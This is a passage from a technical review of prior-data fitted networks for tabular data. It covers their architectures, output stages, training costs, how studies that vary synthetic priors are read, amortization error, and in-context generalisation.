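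Later models process the individual cells within each row. The 2025 version of TabPFN gives every cell its own token and alternates between attention along columns and along rows. This improves predictions, but for n rows and m columns the computation grows as n²m + nm². TabICLv2 first uses column and row attention to compress each row into a single vector, then runs attention across whole rows, which reduces the growth to n² + nm². For a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the second formula is about fifty times smaller. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) adopted the compressed design, with the caveat that early compression can become a bottleneck for tables with very many rows and very many columns.

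| Model | What one token stands for in the final stage | Parameters | Largest supported tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | A row | 26 million | 1,000 rows, 100 columns |
| TabPFN (2025) | A cell | 7 million (classes), 11 million (numbers) | 10,000 rows, 500 columns |
| TabPFN-3 | A compressed row | 53 million (classes), 58 million (numbers) | 1 million rows, 200 columns |
| TabPFN-3.5 | A compressed row | 220 million for both | 1 million rows, 6,000 columns |

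*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) changes the compression stage. TabICLv2 finishes all its column attention before starting row attention, so a column's summary cannot draw on other columns. Kumo Tabular alternates the two, which gave the largest gain of any architectural change in the paper's tests.

Some of these design choices can make the network's predictions deviate from the PPD. The Kumo generator shuffles the columns of its tables, so the exact PPD does not depend on column order. But the network uses column positions to tell features apart, and its predictions change slightly when the order changes. The largest Kumo model therefore averages its predictions over 16 differently ordered and rescaled copies of the table.

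Long contexts cause another problem, because ordinary attention spreads its weight more thinly as rows are added, and a few relevant rows can have too little influence on the prediction. Qu and colleagues tested this for TabICLv2 with one relevant training row among up to 15,000 others. Accuracy on twenty test points near that row collapsed with ordinary attention but stayed at 100 per cent with a correction that sharpens attention as the context grows.

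TabPFN-3's output stage for classes also limits which probabilities it can predict. It computes the probability of a class as the attention-weighted share of context rows with that label, so a class absent from the context gets almost no probability. Given three heads and no tails, such a network has to predict another head with near certainty, even if its prior implies a probability of 4/5. This limit matters little when the context contains every class, but in very small samples it can prevent the network from predicting as the prior implies.

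### Predicting numbers

Müller and colleagues found that neural networks model continuous distributions poorly, so they turned the prediction of numerical targets into classification. Their output stage divides the target's range into bins and assigns a probability to each. Dividing a bin's probability by its width gives the density, so a bin of width 0.1 with probability 0.2 has a density of 2. They set the boundaries using a large sample from the prior, so that each bin has equal prior probability. When the target has no natural limits, they replace the outermost bin on each side with half of a bell curve.

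With enough bins, this output can approximate almost any continuous distribution, including one with two peaks. It also fitted Gaussian processes much better than the more common method of predicting a mean and a variance. TabPFN-3.5 still uses bins.

TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular instead predict 999 quantiles, the values below which the target should fall with probability 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. Their loss for the 0.9 quantile is 0.9 when the prediction is one unit too low and 0.1 when it is one unit too high. The average loss is lowest at the value that the target exceeds one time in ten, so the best possible outputs are the quantiles of the PPD. The 999 predictions may not be in increasing order, so TabICLv2 sorts them by default.

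In preliminary experiments, Qu and colleagues found that quantiles gave better point predictions than bins. Results on a benchmark of 101 regression tables were more mixed. The largest Kumo model came first on 28 of 37 measures of accuracy, but TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2 led on the other nine, which score the predicted density itself or approximate the log loss. The models differ in many ways besides their output stage, so the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect.

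### The 2021 tests

The first evidence that the recipe works came from priors simple enough for other methods to handle. Müller and colleagues started with Gaussian processes whose settings, such as the smoothness of the functions, were fixed and known, so they could compare the network with the exact PPD. They drew inputs at random from a five-dimensional cube, trained networks on the resulting datasets, and measured the log loss on 1,000 new datasets at each of several sizes, up to 2,000 examples. The networks' loss was very close to the exact solution's, and the gap shrank as the number of training datasets grew.

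They then made the smoothness, scale and noise of the functions random as well, which leaves no exact formula. One standard approach, MLE-II, finds the single most plausible setting for each dataset and ignores the uncertainty about it. Another, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), samples settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Müller and colleagues used an efficient version of MCMC called NUTS. Their network had a lower loss than either MLE-II or NUTS. It was 200 times as fast as MLE-II, which is the speed advantage mentioned earlier, and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as NUTS.

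The third prior consisted of small neural networks with random weights, known as Bayesian neural networks. One version had three inputs and five units per layer, and the other had eight inputs and 64 units per layer. Each of 100 test datasets had 100 labelled examples and 200 queries. Here the trained network was compared with NUTS and with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. Variational inference took about 1,000 times as long as the trained network to reach the same loss, and NUTS took about 10,000 times as long.

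These ratios compare NUTS on an ordinary processor with the trained network on a graphics card, although NUTS would have been even slower on the card. They also leave out training time, which was at most a few days on one card. Without an exact solution for the second and third priors, the results show only that the network came closer to the PPD than the other methods did, not how far from it the network remained.

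Müller and colleagues also applied the method to twenty real tables, using samples with thirty labelled examples. Training on a prior over neural networks of varying size and shape took 3 hours and 14 minutes, and the trained network took 13 seconds to run on the whole benchmark. A Bayesian neural network fitted by variational inference took 12 hours, and the tree-based method XGBoost took 21 hours. Both times include a search for good settings on each table. Even with training included, the new method therefore took less time than either alternative on this benchmark, though this comparison ignores differences in hardware and excludes an earlier search for good settings of the prior on six other tables.

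The tests covered fairly simple priors, and every comparison with the PPD used datasets drawn from the training prior. The tests did not measure how closely larger networks match the PPD of richer priors.

### What training costs and what it buys

The largest Kumo classifier, released in November 2026, has 214 million parameters. It trained from scratch on about 138 million synthetic tables in three stages:

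| Stage | Rows per table | Tables | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 128 million | 7,212 |
| 2 | 400 to 10,240 | 7.7 million | 2,285 |
| 3 | 200 to 60,000 | 2.3 million | 2,120 |

The total of about 11,600 GPU-hours is just under eight days on the 64 H100 graphics cards that the team used. The version that predicts numbers required a separate run of about the same length. Smaller models need much less compute. TabICLv2, with 28 million parameters, trained on about 35 million tables in 24.5 GPU-days, or roughly 590 GPU-hours.

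Training is done in stages because long tables take a lot of compute. A table in the third stage takes about sixteen times as much as one in the first. Qu and colleagues at NVIDIA also tested the largest model after each stage on a benchmark with tables of up to a million rows. After stage 1 it performed about as well as the finished model on tables of up to about 1,000 training rows, and after stage 2 on tables of up to about 10,000. This fits the derivation above, in which the loss averages only over the kinds of table in the training data, including their sizes.

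Applying a trained model to a new table takes seconds or minutes. For a context of a million rows, one pass of TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds on a single H100, and the default setting averages eight passes. Context rows never attend to queries, so the model can store its intermediate results for the context and reuse them for later queries. With a stored context of 50,000 rows, Prior Labs measured prediction times of 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per new row. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, that model takes up to twice as long as TabPFN-3 to process a large context but is equally fast on a single new row once it has stored the context. Very large tables remain difficult because doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the time.

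The network therefore needs to be trained only once, and predictions on each later table take little computation. If each use replaces a four-hour automated model search, a training run of 11,600 hours has saved as much time as it took after about 2,900 tables, counting every machine's hours equally. Training a network also lets a designer use priors that can only be sampled from, which MCMC and variational inference usually can't handle, as Müller and colleagues point out in their 2025 position paper.

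But each training run covers only one prior. Someone using MCMC can change an assumption and rerun the analysis on the same dataset, while a PFN designer who changes the generator generally has to train the network again. Shorter runs reduce the computation this takes. In the Kumo experiments, a run of 100,000 steps with a small model took about four and a half hours on eight graphics cards. However, changes to the prior mattered more with longer training in these experiments, so a short run may understate a change's effect on the finished model.

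## Whether changing the prior changes the model as intended

If the generator controls a network's inductive bias, changing only the tables the network is trained on should change its predictions in a corresponding way. Comparing released models is a poor test of this, because a new release usually changes the architecture and the training along with the prior. A few studies have varied the prior alone. They leave little doubt that the prior affects accuracy, but they provide much less evidence that a particular change has the effect its designer intended.

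### Twelve priors and one small network

Bouadi and colleagues trained a copy of the same small network on each of twelve priors: three existing generators and nine combinations of the modules in O'PRIOR. The network, nanoTabPFN, is a compact open-source version of the 2025 TabPFN. They trained each copy on 40,000 synthetic tables of 512 to 1,024 rows and 3 to 50 columns, with the same optimiser and no tuning. They then tested each copy on 52 real classification datasets, of which 21 came from TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular models, and 31 from OpenML-CC18, an older collection.

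The table below gives the average ROC-AUC. With two classes, this is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. "Single-mechanism" priors generate each synthetic table from one type of equation, while "hybrid" priors combine several types in one causal graph. "Realism" adds missing cells, outliers and noise, and "shift" adds hidden causes, shortcuts and differences between context and query rows.

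| Prior | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) generator | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL generator, the predecessor of TabICLv2's | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Single-mechanism | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Hybrid | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Single-mechanism and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Single-mechanism, moderate realism | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| Single-mechanism, strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
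| Single-mechanism and hybrid, strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Single-mechanism, shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Single-mechanism and hybrid, shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| Full O'PRIOR, from mild to harsh | 0.819 | 0.825 |

In tests by Bouadi and colleagues, adding realism or shift to a prior raised the average score only when the prior had no hybrid graphs. Adding strong realism to the single-mechanism prior raised the score by 0.043 on TabArena and 0.072 on OpenML-CC18, but adding it to a prior with hybrid graphs lowered the score by 0.003 and 0.030. Adding the shift module raised the scores by 0.013 and 0.040 without hybrid graphs and lowered them by 0.013 and 0.025 with them. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that varied mechanisms, realism and shift each contribute independently, but these results support that only for priors without hybrid graphs. The averages have no margins of error, so some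 of the smaller differences may be chance, but the effect of each module changes sign on both benchmarks. A designer who tested either module only on the simple prior would have wrongly expected it to help the richer one.

The full pipeline also did worse on TabArena than hybrid graphs alone. Bouadi and colleagues suggest that a network can't learn so much variety from 40,000 tables, and that the gradual schedule uses up early training on easy tables. They expect the combination of all graph types and strong realism to do best with a larger training budget. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it with a longer run.

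Lower accuracy might even mean that the shift module works. As in the earlier shortcut example, a model that relies less on potentially misleading columns is less accurate on data where nothing shifts. But accuracy would also fall if the module used up training without teaching the model anything useful. Telling these explanations apart requires test data whose query rows differ from the context, and Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks do not fully capture such data. Their claim of improved robustness therefore has little direct support.

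### From small runs to full scale

The score of 0.576 for the 2022 TabPFN generator is barely better than guessing, but Hollmann and colleagues trained a strong model on the same prior. They used about nine million tables, more than 200 times as many as the run that produced this score. The low score probably reflects how slowly a small network learns from this prior more than what it would eventually learn.

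Bouadi and colleagues found similar evidence when they fitted a simple linear classifier to the networks' internal representations of seven real datasets. On the Vehicle dataset, the classifier reached 67 per cent accuracy using the last layer of the O'PRIOR network, against 40 per cent for the TabICLv2 prior, 33 per cent for the TabPFN prior and 39 per cent for a network with random weights. On the Segment dataset, the figures were 83, 53, 31 and 55 per cent, in the same order. Training on the two older priors had therefore done little or nothing to improve the last layer on these two datasets. The TabICLv2 prior nevertheless produced a competitive model after training on about 35 million tables.

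Türkmen and colleagues also trained nanoTabPFN on different priors, but used 250,000 tables for each and found much smaller differences. On 16 TabArena datasets, the nine synthetic priors scored between 0.833 and 0.866, and the two modelled on the 2022 TabPFN generator scored 0.852 and 0.857. The longer training may not explain the whole contrast with O'PRIOR, because the two studies also used different test datasets, table sizes and versions of the TabPFN prior. Still, the gap between the best and worst synthetic priors was 0.258 in O'PRIOR and 0.033 in this study, which is a good reason not to read the O'PRIOR scores as a ranking of finished models.

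Longer training can shrink the effect of a prior, but in the Kumo experiments it increased the effect. A small run can therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of changing the prior, and nobody has a reliable rule for telling which it will do.

Türkmen and colleagues also built two priors from real tables. One always used the table's original target column and scored 0.781, the lowest of all. The other picked a random column as the target each time and scored 0.844. Randomizing the target made more difference than any choice among the synthetic priors, although the two sets of tables were similar on the study's summary statistics. Türkmen and colleagues think the random targets helped by creating more varied problems from the same few tables.

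Resemblance between synthetic and real data is also a weak predictor of where a finished model will succeed. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* tested whether four models did relatively well on the real tables that their generators came close to, using 21 structural measures such as the share of categorical columns and the strength of the link between features and target. TabICLv2's generator had the broadest coverage, coming close to 57.9 per cent of TabArena's classification datasets, and TabICLv2 was also the most accurate of the four. But the association between coverage and performance mostly disappeared after the analysis removed each model's average coverage. The measures leave out much that could matter, including the shape of the boundary between classes.

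### Choosing priors for a mixture

Mitra, a model from Amazon, came out of an attempt to choose priors by explicit criteria. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, in *MITRA*, trained one network on each of six candidate priors, then tested every network on real tables and on synthetic tables from all six. They looked for three properties:

- **Performance:** the network trained on this prior does well on real tables.
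- **Diversity:** the network finds it hard to predict new tables from its own prior, which suggests that the prior doesn't keep generating the same few patterns.
- **Distinctiveness:** networks trained on the other priors predict this prior's tables poorly, so it adds something they lack.

The diversity measure can mislead because tables with mostly random labels are also hard to predict. One candidate prior generated labels with random forests, which average many decision trees. The network trained on it had the lowest AUC of the six on new tables from the same prior, 0.761, but it also did worst on real tables. The first criterion is needed because hard tables are useful only if they contain something to learn.

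Zhang and colleagues tested mixtures by starting with SCMs and adding tree-based priors one at a time. They compared the resulting networks by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head results. A 63-point lead means winning about 59 per cent of comparisons, and ratings are comparable only within the same pool of models.

| Training mixture | Elo |
|---|---|
| SCMs only | 1000 |
| SCMs + gradient boosting | 1028 |
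| SCMs + directly sampled forests | 1058 |
| SCMs + extra trees | 1063 |
| SCMs + extra trees + directly sampled forests | 1050 |
| SCMs + extra trees + gradient boosting | 1076 |
| All six priors (Mitra) | 1062 |

Mixing any of the tree-based priors with SCMs improved on SCMs alone, but the criteria did less well at predicting which additions would help most. The network trained on SCMs already scored 0.960 on tables from directly sampled forests, compared with 0.751 on tables from extra trees. By the distinctiveness criterion, the forests should therefore have added little, but they raised the rating by 58 points, almost as much as extra trees did. Adding the forests hurt only when the mixture already included extra trees, so a component's value depended on the rest of the prior, as it did with O'PRIOR's modules.

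The mixture of three priors also beat the full mixture, but Zhang and colleagues released the full one because it represents tree-based rules more completely and did better when labelled examples were scarce.

### What Mitra-v2 changed

Amazon announced Mitra-v2 in November 2026. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses a modified version of O'PRIOR's hybrid graphs, the component that had done best on TabArena in the small experiment.

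| | Mitra | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% SCMs, 50% trees | 35% SCMs, 35% hybrid graphs, 30% trees |
| Largest training context | 512 rows | 5,120 rows |
| Most columns in training | 16 | 50 |
| Synthetic tables | 45 million | 28.7 million for classification |
| Main optimiser | AdamW | Muon |

Mitra-v2 had lower error than Mitra on all 26 TabArena classification datasets that both could handle. But Tao and colleagues made all these changes together and acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate each change's effect. It is therefore unclear whether hybrid graphs help as much in a full training run as they did in the O'PRIOR study.

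Much of Mitra-v2's accuracy also depends on how it is used after pretraining. By default, the system briefly retrains eight copies of the network on each new dataset and averages their predictions. In one test on numerical targets, giving the network up to 32,768 labelled rows instead of 8,192 raised its rating by 87.5 Elo points, with the same prior and weights.

Tao and colleagues set the mixture's percentages by hand and found that varying them made no large difference to accuracy. Bayes' rule suggests that this is because the rows of a table can outweigh a moderate change in the prior. Suppose the designer changes the weights of SCMs and hybrid graphs from 35 per cent each to 56 and 14 per cent. For a table that comes from a hybrid graph, the prior odds of the correct explanation fall from 1:1 to 1:4. If each labelled row is 10 per cent more probable under the correct explanation, about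 fifteen rows cancel the change, because 1.1^15 is roughly 4, and Mitra-v2 never trained on a context of fewer than 160 rows. An explanation with zero prior weight stays at zero regardless of the number of rows, so a designer has firmer control over what a prior excludes than over moderate differences in weight. In practice, the components overlap, so removing one may matter less than this calculation implies.

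### Where synthetic-only models stand

Networks trained only on synthetic tables are now among the most accurate models for real tables. Neuralk-AI reports the official TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026, which had 109 entries. LimiX-2-1016 was first, and Kumo-Tabular, which NVIDIA trained on synthetic tables, was second. Neuralk-AI's Seldon, also trained only on synthetic tables, was fourth. Its Elo was 1904, 94 points behind the leader, on a scale where a random forest with default settings has 1000. Its margin of error overlapped with those of the three entries above it. Seldon-Mini, with 27 million parameters, was seventh.

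Kong (2026) announced Amazon's model in *Mitra-v2* on 10 November and said it led the single models on TabArena. The technical report's figures date from 3 September and do not include Kumo-Tabular, LimiX-2 or Seldon. On that earlier leaderboard, Mitra-v2 was about level with Google's TabFM, with 1,775 points to TabFM's 1,774.

These rankings show that a synthetic prior can be good enough for very accurate prediction, but not which of its assumptions were responsible, because the models also differ in architecture, size and training.

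### Biases that show up in behaviour

Average accuracy is an imprecise test of control over a model's inductive bias, because very different biases can produce the same average. Neuralk-AI also built ten probes, each isolating one difficulty, from synthetic tables for which it could calculate the best possible accuracy.

One probe uses the parity rule mentioned earlier (whether eight binary columns contain an odd number of ones), with 5 per cent of the labels flipped. Seldon, Seldon-Mini and Xiaomi-TabLDM all reached the best possible accuracy, 95.4 per cent. TabFM reached 93.8 per cent and Kumo-Tabular 67.4 per cent, while the other five models scored between 50.8 and 63.3 per cent.

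Another probe uses the sign of sin(50x) as the label, which switches rapidly as x grows. Seldon scored 91.7 per cent, where the maximum possible was 94.5 per cent. Xiaomi-TabLDM, which had solved parity, scored 59.8 per cent, and TabICLv2 was at chance. So even among models trained on broadly similar causal graphs, there is no single ordering of rules from simple to complex.

These differences may come from how the models encode their inputs rather than from their priors. Seldon-Mini and the smallest Kumo model have the same size and a similar design, but only Seldon-Mini solved parity. Seldon converts each number into a set of waves of different frequencies before processing it, and so does TabFM, which nearly solved parity. Xiaomi-TabLDM's result shows that parity alone is a poor guide to how a model handles rapid oscillation. Training one architecture on both companies' priors would separate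 the effect of the prior from that of the input encoding.

Half of Seldon's training tables had missing cells, while TabICLv2's had none. But on the probe that removes values from a column depending on what those values are, every model lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy. Seldon-Mini ranked ninth or tenth of 15 models on Neuralk-AI's 21 real datasets with missing cells, about the same as on the full set of 124, so including missing cells in the prior gave it no obvious special advantage. Ranks are a crude measure, though, and other models may have had similar training or may fill gaps well enough before the table reaches the network.

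The prior should matter most when data are scarce. *When Data Is Scarce* (van Leeuwen and van Erp, ICML 2026) compared PFNs with conventional Bayesian models on samples of fewer than 500 rows. The conventional models had the correct formula and only needed to estimate its parameters. The study varied how informative their parameter priors were, to find how much prior knowledge they needed to match a PFN. The PFNs remained competitive even when these priors were strong and well calibrated.

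This is a demanding test for the PFN, because the conventional model started with the right formula while the PFN had to infer the relationship from the data. If the parameters come from the conventional model's prior, no method can have a lower average log loss than the exact Bayesian calculation, so a PFN can at best match it. The result suggests that a broad prior over many kinds of table can still strongly guide predictions in a small sample. Van Leeuwen and van Erp also found that PFNs beat traditional regression and tree-based methods on small samples from TabArena.

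### Priors that outsiders cannot read

Other models besides the 2025 TabPFN have priors that outsiders cannot inspect. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* looked for reproducible generators among the models on TabArena that train mainly on synthetic data. It could exactly reproduce only those of TabICL and TabICLv2. The published descriptions of Mitra's and TabSwift's generators were detailed enough for an approximation, but TabFM's paper gave too little detail for one.

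Amazon's release of Mitra-v2 follows this pattern. It includes the weights, the code for using and fine-tuning the model, and the evaluation results, but not the synthetic-data generators or their configurations. Tao and colleagues know what mixture of priors they intended, but they can't recover how often each prior actually appeared in training because they did not log everything needed.

Open code lets other researchers use a prior for purposes its designers did not plan. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) chooses settings for other learning methods using tasks drawn from TabICLv2's generator and no benchmark data.

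Choosing among priors by testing models on real data, as Hollmann and colleagues did, lets information from those data into the prior, and the published code doesn't show it. Mitra's first criterion is explicitly based on such tests. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 single priors and mixtures on TabRepo, which was also one of the benchmarks in their main results, though they did not pick the top scorer. Choosing one option from 21 can carry at most about 4.4 bits of information, which is far too little to copy a dataset, but many rounds of such choices can fit a prior to what is typical of a benchmark.

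The practice is common enough that benchmark users correct for it. Of the 300 datasets in the TALENT collection, 26 served as development data for the 2025 TabPFN or TabICLv2, and Tao and colleagues exclude these from their main comparison. *TabPFN-3.5* describes its prior as "tuned towards" tables with many columns, as well as the many-category columns and grouped rows mentioned earlier. This tuning could have been based on general knowledge of what users need or on repeated tests on particular datasets.

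If designers choose a prior's range because it scores well on a benchmark, the score may partly reflect a fit to the benchmark's datasets and so overstate performance on new data. A range chosen from general knowledge isn't tuned to the benchmark in this way. The final code looks the same in both cases, so an auditor would also need a record of the priors the designers rejected and the datasets they used to reject them.

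## Checking that the network learned the prior it was given

The code for a prior specifies what the network should learn, but the network's predictions come from its trained weights, so the prior controls them only as far as training succeeds. The remaining gap is the amortization error, which is the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution to the network's output, averaged over datasets drawn from the prior. If this error is large, changing an assumption in the generator may not change the predictions as intended.

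Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, split the amortization error into three parts:

- Estimation error comes from training on a limited number of simulated datasets. In theory, it shrinks in proportion to one over that number.
- Approximation error would remain even with the best weights the architecture allows. Reducing it takes a larger or different network. TabPFN-3's output stage, which gives almost no probability to a class absent from the context, is a likely source.
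- Optimization error is the gap between the weights that training reaches and the best weights for the same training data. Neither longer training nor a larger network is guaranteed to reduce it.

### Measuring the gap against a reference

Measuring the network's error requires the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD) or a close approximation, and nobody can compute either for the causal-graph priors behind current tabular models. A standard sampler would have to average over every hidden node, account for the tables that TabICLv2's filters reject, and move between graphs with different numbers of unknowns. Müller and colleagues used simpler priors in their 2021 tests, and where no exact solution existed, the sampling method they used for comparison predicted worse than the network. Hülskamp and colleagues report that the released code covers only some of those tests and, as they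 understand it, contains inconsistencies.

They therefore kept realistic features and simplified the labels. The TabICL generator produces the columns, with their correlations, categories and irregular distributions, and a small random neural network then assigns each row one of two labels. This labelling network has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The features carry no information about these weights, so only the weights are unknown, and MCMC can sample them.

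Hülskamp and colleagues trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on this prior, using 3.2 million tables per network. They tested the networks on 512 simulated tasks per labelling design, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. To compute a reference posterior predictive distribution (PPD), they ran 24 MCMC chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Adding chains beyond about twelve made little difference, which suggests that the reference is close to the exact PPD, although MCMC can't guarantee this.

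The networks performed almost as well as the reference at all context sizes. The gap depended on which table sizes were common in training. In a parallel test with Gaussian features, networks trained on uniformly distributed table sizes deviated mainly on small contexts, while those trained mostly on small tables deviated on large ones.

The average divergence was small, but with 1,024 or more context rows, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80 per cent of the total, mostly near the boundary between the two classes. With 4,096 rows, the largest network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs, and for two thirds when training had favoured small tables. A calibration check would not have revealed these errors, because the network's probabilities matched the label frequencies almost perfectly on average.

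In another test, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3, which made the inputs unusual without changing the labelling rule. The exact posterior predictive distribution under the training prior was still the right target, because the labelling network's weights do not depend on the features. At every context size from 64 rows up, the trained network's predictions moved further from this target as the multiplier increased. A network can therefore depart from its prior on inputs that were rare in training, even when the prior's assumptions about labels are correct.

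Networks that predict numbers also came close to their reference. Most of the gap came from tables with little noise, where the posterior narrows quickly and the network's forecasts stay too wide. The gap looks smaller on the largest of these tables, partly because the network predicted better and partly because the reference got worse.

A much simpler prior allows a comparison with exact inference. *LinearPFN* (2026) trains a network to find which variables and interactions matter in a linear model. On 2,299 datasets small enough to calculate the exact posterior, the typical error in the coefficients was 0.050 for exact inference and 0.065 for the network. Amortization therefore added about 30 per cent to the error, a noticeable increase for anyone who needs the coefficients. The network's AUC was only 0.009 lower than that of exact inference.

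### Reading the prior back from the network

Comparing predictions can miss differences in the prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* describes two priors over regression coefficients, one bell-shaped and the other with extra weight near zero, that lead to the same average prediction for a new input, even though one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two.

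The same paper recovers a network's prior by generating data from the network. Starting with an empty context, a researcher samples a coin toss from the network's forecast, adds it to the context, and repeats this until the sequence is long. The share of heads in the sequence is one sample of θ from the network's implicit prior. For a network trained on the uniform coin prior, many samples of θ were spread almost uniformly. When the context began with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the samples closely matched the exact posterior.

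This check needs only the network's predictions, but it assumes that the generated sequences eventually behave as if order did not matter. Tests of a related condition on TabPFN have been inconclusive because they require many simulations, so the method is better established for coin flips than for tabular data.

### Comparing independently trained networks

Without a reference to compare against, a designer can still train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and on different simulated tables. Hülskamp and colleagues use an identity to split the copies' average amortization error into the shared error that remains in their averaged forecast and the error that averaging removes.

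Suppose two networks predict the next toss after three heads, and the exact PPD gives heads a probability of 0.8. The errors below are KL divergences from that PPD.

| The two forecasts | Average error | Shared error | Removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.0351 | 0 | 0.0351 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.0586 | 0.0542 | 0.0044 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.0915 | 0.0915 | 0 |

Without knowing the PPD, a designer can use simulated data to estimate the last column but not the shared error. In the bottom row, both networks are wrong but agree perfectly, and adding more copies with the same fault would not reveal it. Such a fault could come from a bug in the training code or from the architecture. All copies of TabPFN-3, for instance, would share the limit of its output stage. So although disagreement proves that some copies have departed from the PPD, agreement is weak evidence that they have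 learned it.

Hülskamp and colleagues measured how disagreement between networks changes with the number of different tables each network sees in training, holding the number of training steps fixed. Estimation error fell at close to the expected rate, but disagreement levelled off after about 10,000 tables. Between that point and the largest training sets, the share of real test rows on which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent. For nanoTabPFN, it fell from 6.7 to 3.7 per cent, which is weaker evidence that disagreement persists.

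Increasing the network's size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the disagreement rate from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. Since estimation error was almost zero, Hülskamp and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimization error, perhaps with some approximation error. Their measurements show that the disagreement is concentrated on a few inputs, which they think are rare under the prior.

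Averaging the copies' forecasts, as a deep ensemble does, removes the part of the error that differs between them. With contexts of 1,000 rows, ensembles of four to eight small networks improved the log score on real tables by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent over their average member. Methods that need less computation, because they vary a single set of trained weights, gave smaller and less reliable gains.

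The gain from ensembling persisted when Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size TabICLv2 classifiers, each with 27.5 million parameters, for 27.5 per cent of the official number of training steps. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification datasets in TabArena and its best member on 27. Its Elo rating was 1552, compared with 1460 to 1514 for the members and 1575 for the official model. Later training stages made every member more accurate, but the ensemble's advantage stayed at 0.7 to 0.9 per cent on a larger set of classification tables.

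Training the eight members in parallel takes about 37 per cent of the official model's training time but three times the computation, and each prediction takes eight times as much computation. Four members give about 85 per cent of the gain. For a designer who wants the network to follow the prior, an ensemble is worthwhile mainly because it removes errors specific to individual training runs, though it doesn't remove errors that all the members share.

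### From simulated data to real data

On real data, amortization error is only one source of loss. Hülskamp and colleagues compare a network with an ideal forecaster who knows the true process behind every dataset, and break down the network's extra loss as follows:

extra loss = coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate, where a task is a process paired with a context size. The training objective targets only the amortization error term.

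Context error is the extra expected loss that comes from having limited data. After seeing three heads, even an exact Bayesian with the correct prior doesn't know θ, so it has a higher expected loss than someone who does.

The other three terms make up the prior error. Coverage measures how far real processes are from the closest ones in the prior. Suppose the prior contains only a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and the real coin lands heads with probability 0.7. The fair coin is the closest match, and predicting 1/2 instead of 0.7 adds an average of 0.082 nats of log loss per toss.

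The off-support term compares the network with that closest match. An exact Bayesian with this prior predicts 1/2 on every toss after the first tail, so the term is zero. A network that learned to predict 0.7 from a long record of tosses would have an off-support term of −0.082, which cancels the coverage error. The term is positive if the network does worse than the closest match. Context sizes that never occur in training also count as off-support.

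Transport measures whether real data contain more of the tasks the network handles badly than the prior does. Suppose half the tasks in the prior are easy, with an extra loss of 0.02, and half are hard, with 0.10. The average under the prior is 0.06. If 80 per cent of real tasks are hard, the average rises to 0.084, so transport adds 0.024. If most real tasks are easy, transport is negative. A prior with unrealistic proportions can therefore do little harm if the network performs about equally well on all the tasks it contains.

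Separating the terms matters because more training can't teach the network a process that the generator leaves out, and a wider generator doesn't fix a poorly trained network. But Hülskamp and colleagues have not measured the prior-error terms for any PFN on real data, and they describe doing so as an open problem.

Disagreement between networks is also harder to interpret on real data, because it mixes amortization error with the effects of a mismatched prior. For the full-size classifiers, the median divergence between networks was 0.0011 on 30 datasets within the range of the training tables. It was 0.0043 on 38 datasets that were larger or wider than those tables, had more classes, or had test rows from a different period or group than their context rows. High disagreement can therefore be a sign that a dataset is unusual for the network, but it doesn't show which assumption failed.

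### When networks generalise beyond their training tasks

The off-support term can be negative, because networks sometimes generalise to tasks that their training distribution excludes. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with eight input variables. They drew a fixed list of coefficient vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only those vectors to generate the training data.

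The exact Bayesian predictor for this training distribution averages the listed vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the context. For the full Gaussian distribution, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero. With up to about 64 listed vectors, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor for the list and did poorly on new vectors. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression and eventually did about as well on new vectors.

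The critical length was between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. More training moved the network towards the list if the list was shorter than this, but towards ridge regression if it was longer, even though following the longer list would have given a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the critical length, while adding capacity to a small network raised it.

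*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising the list gives a lower loss, but requires a more complicated network as the list gets longer, while the complexity of the general rule stays the same. A model of this trade-off with three fitted constants predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. The model also implies that a network can use the general rule temporarily and then memorise the list, because with enough training the lower loss of memorisation outweighs its complexity.

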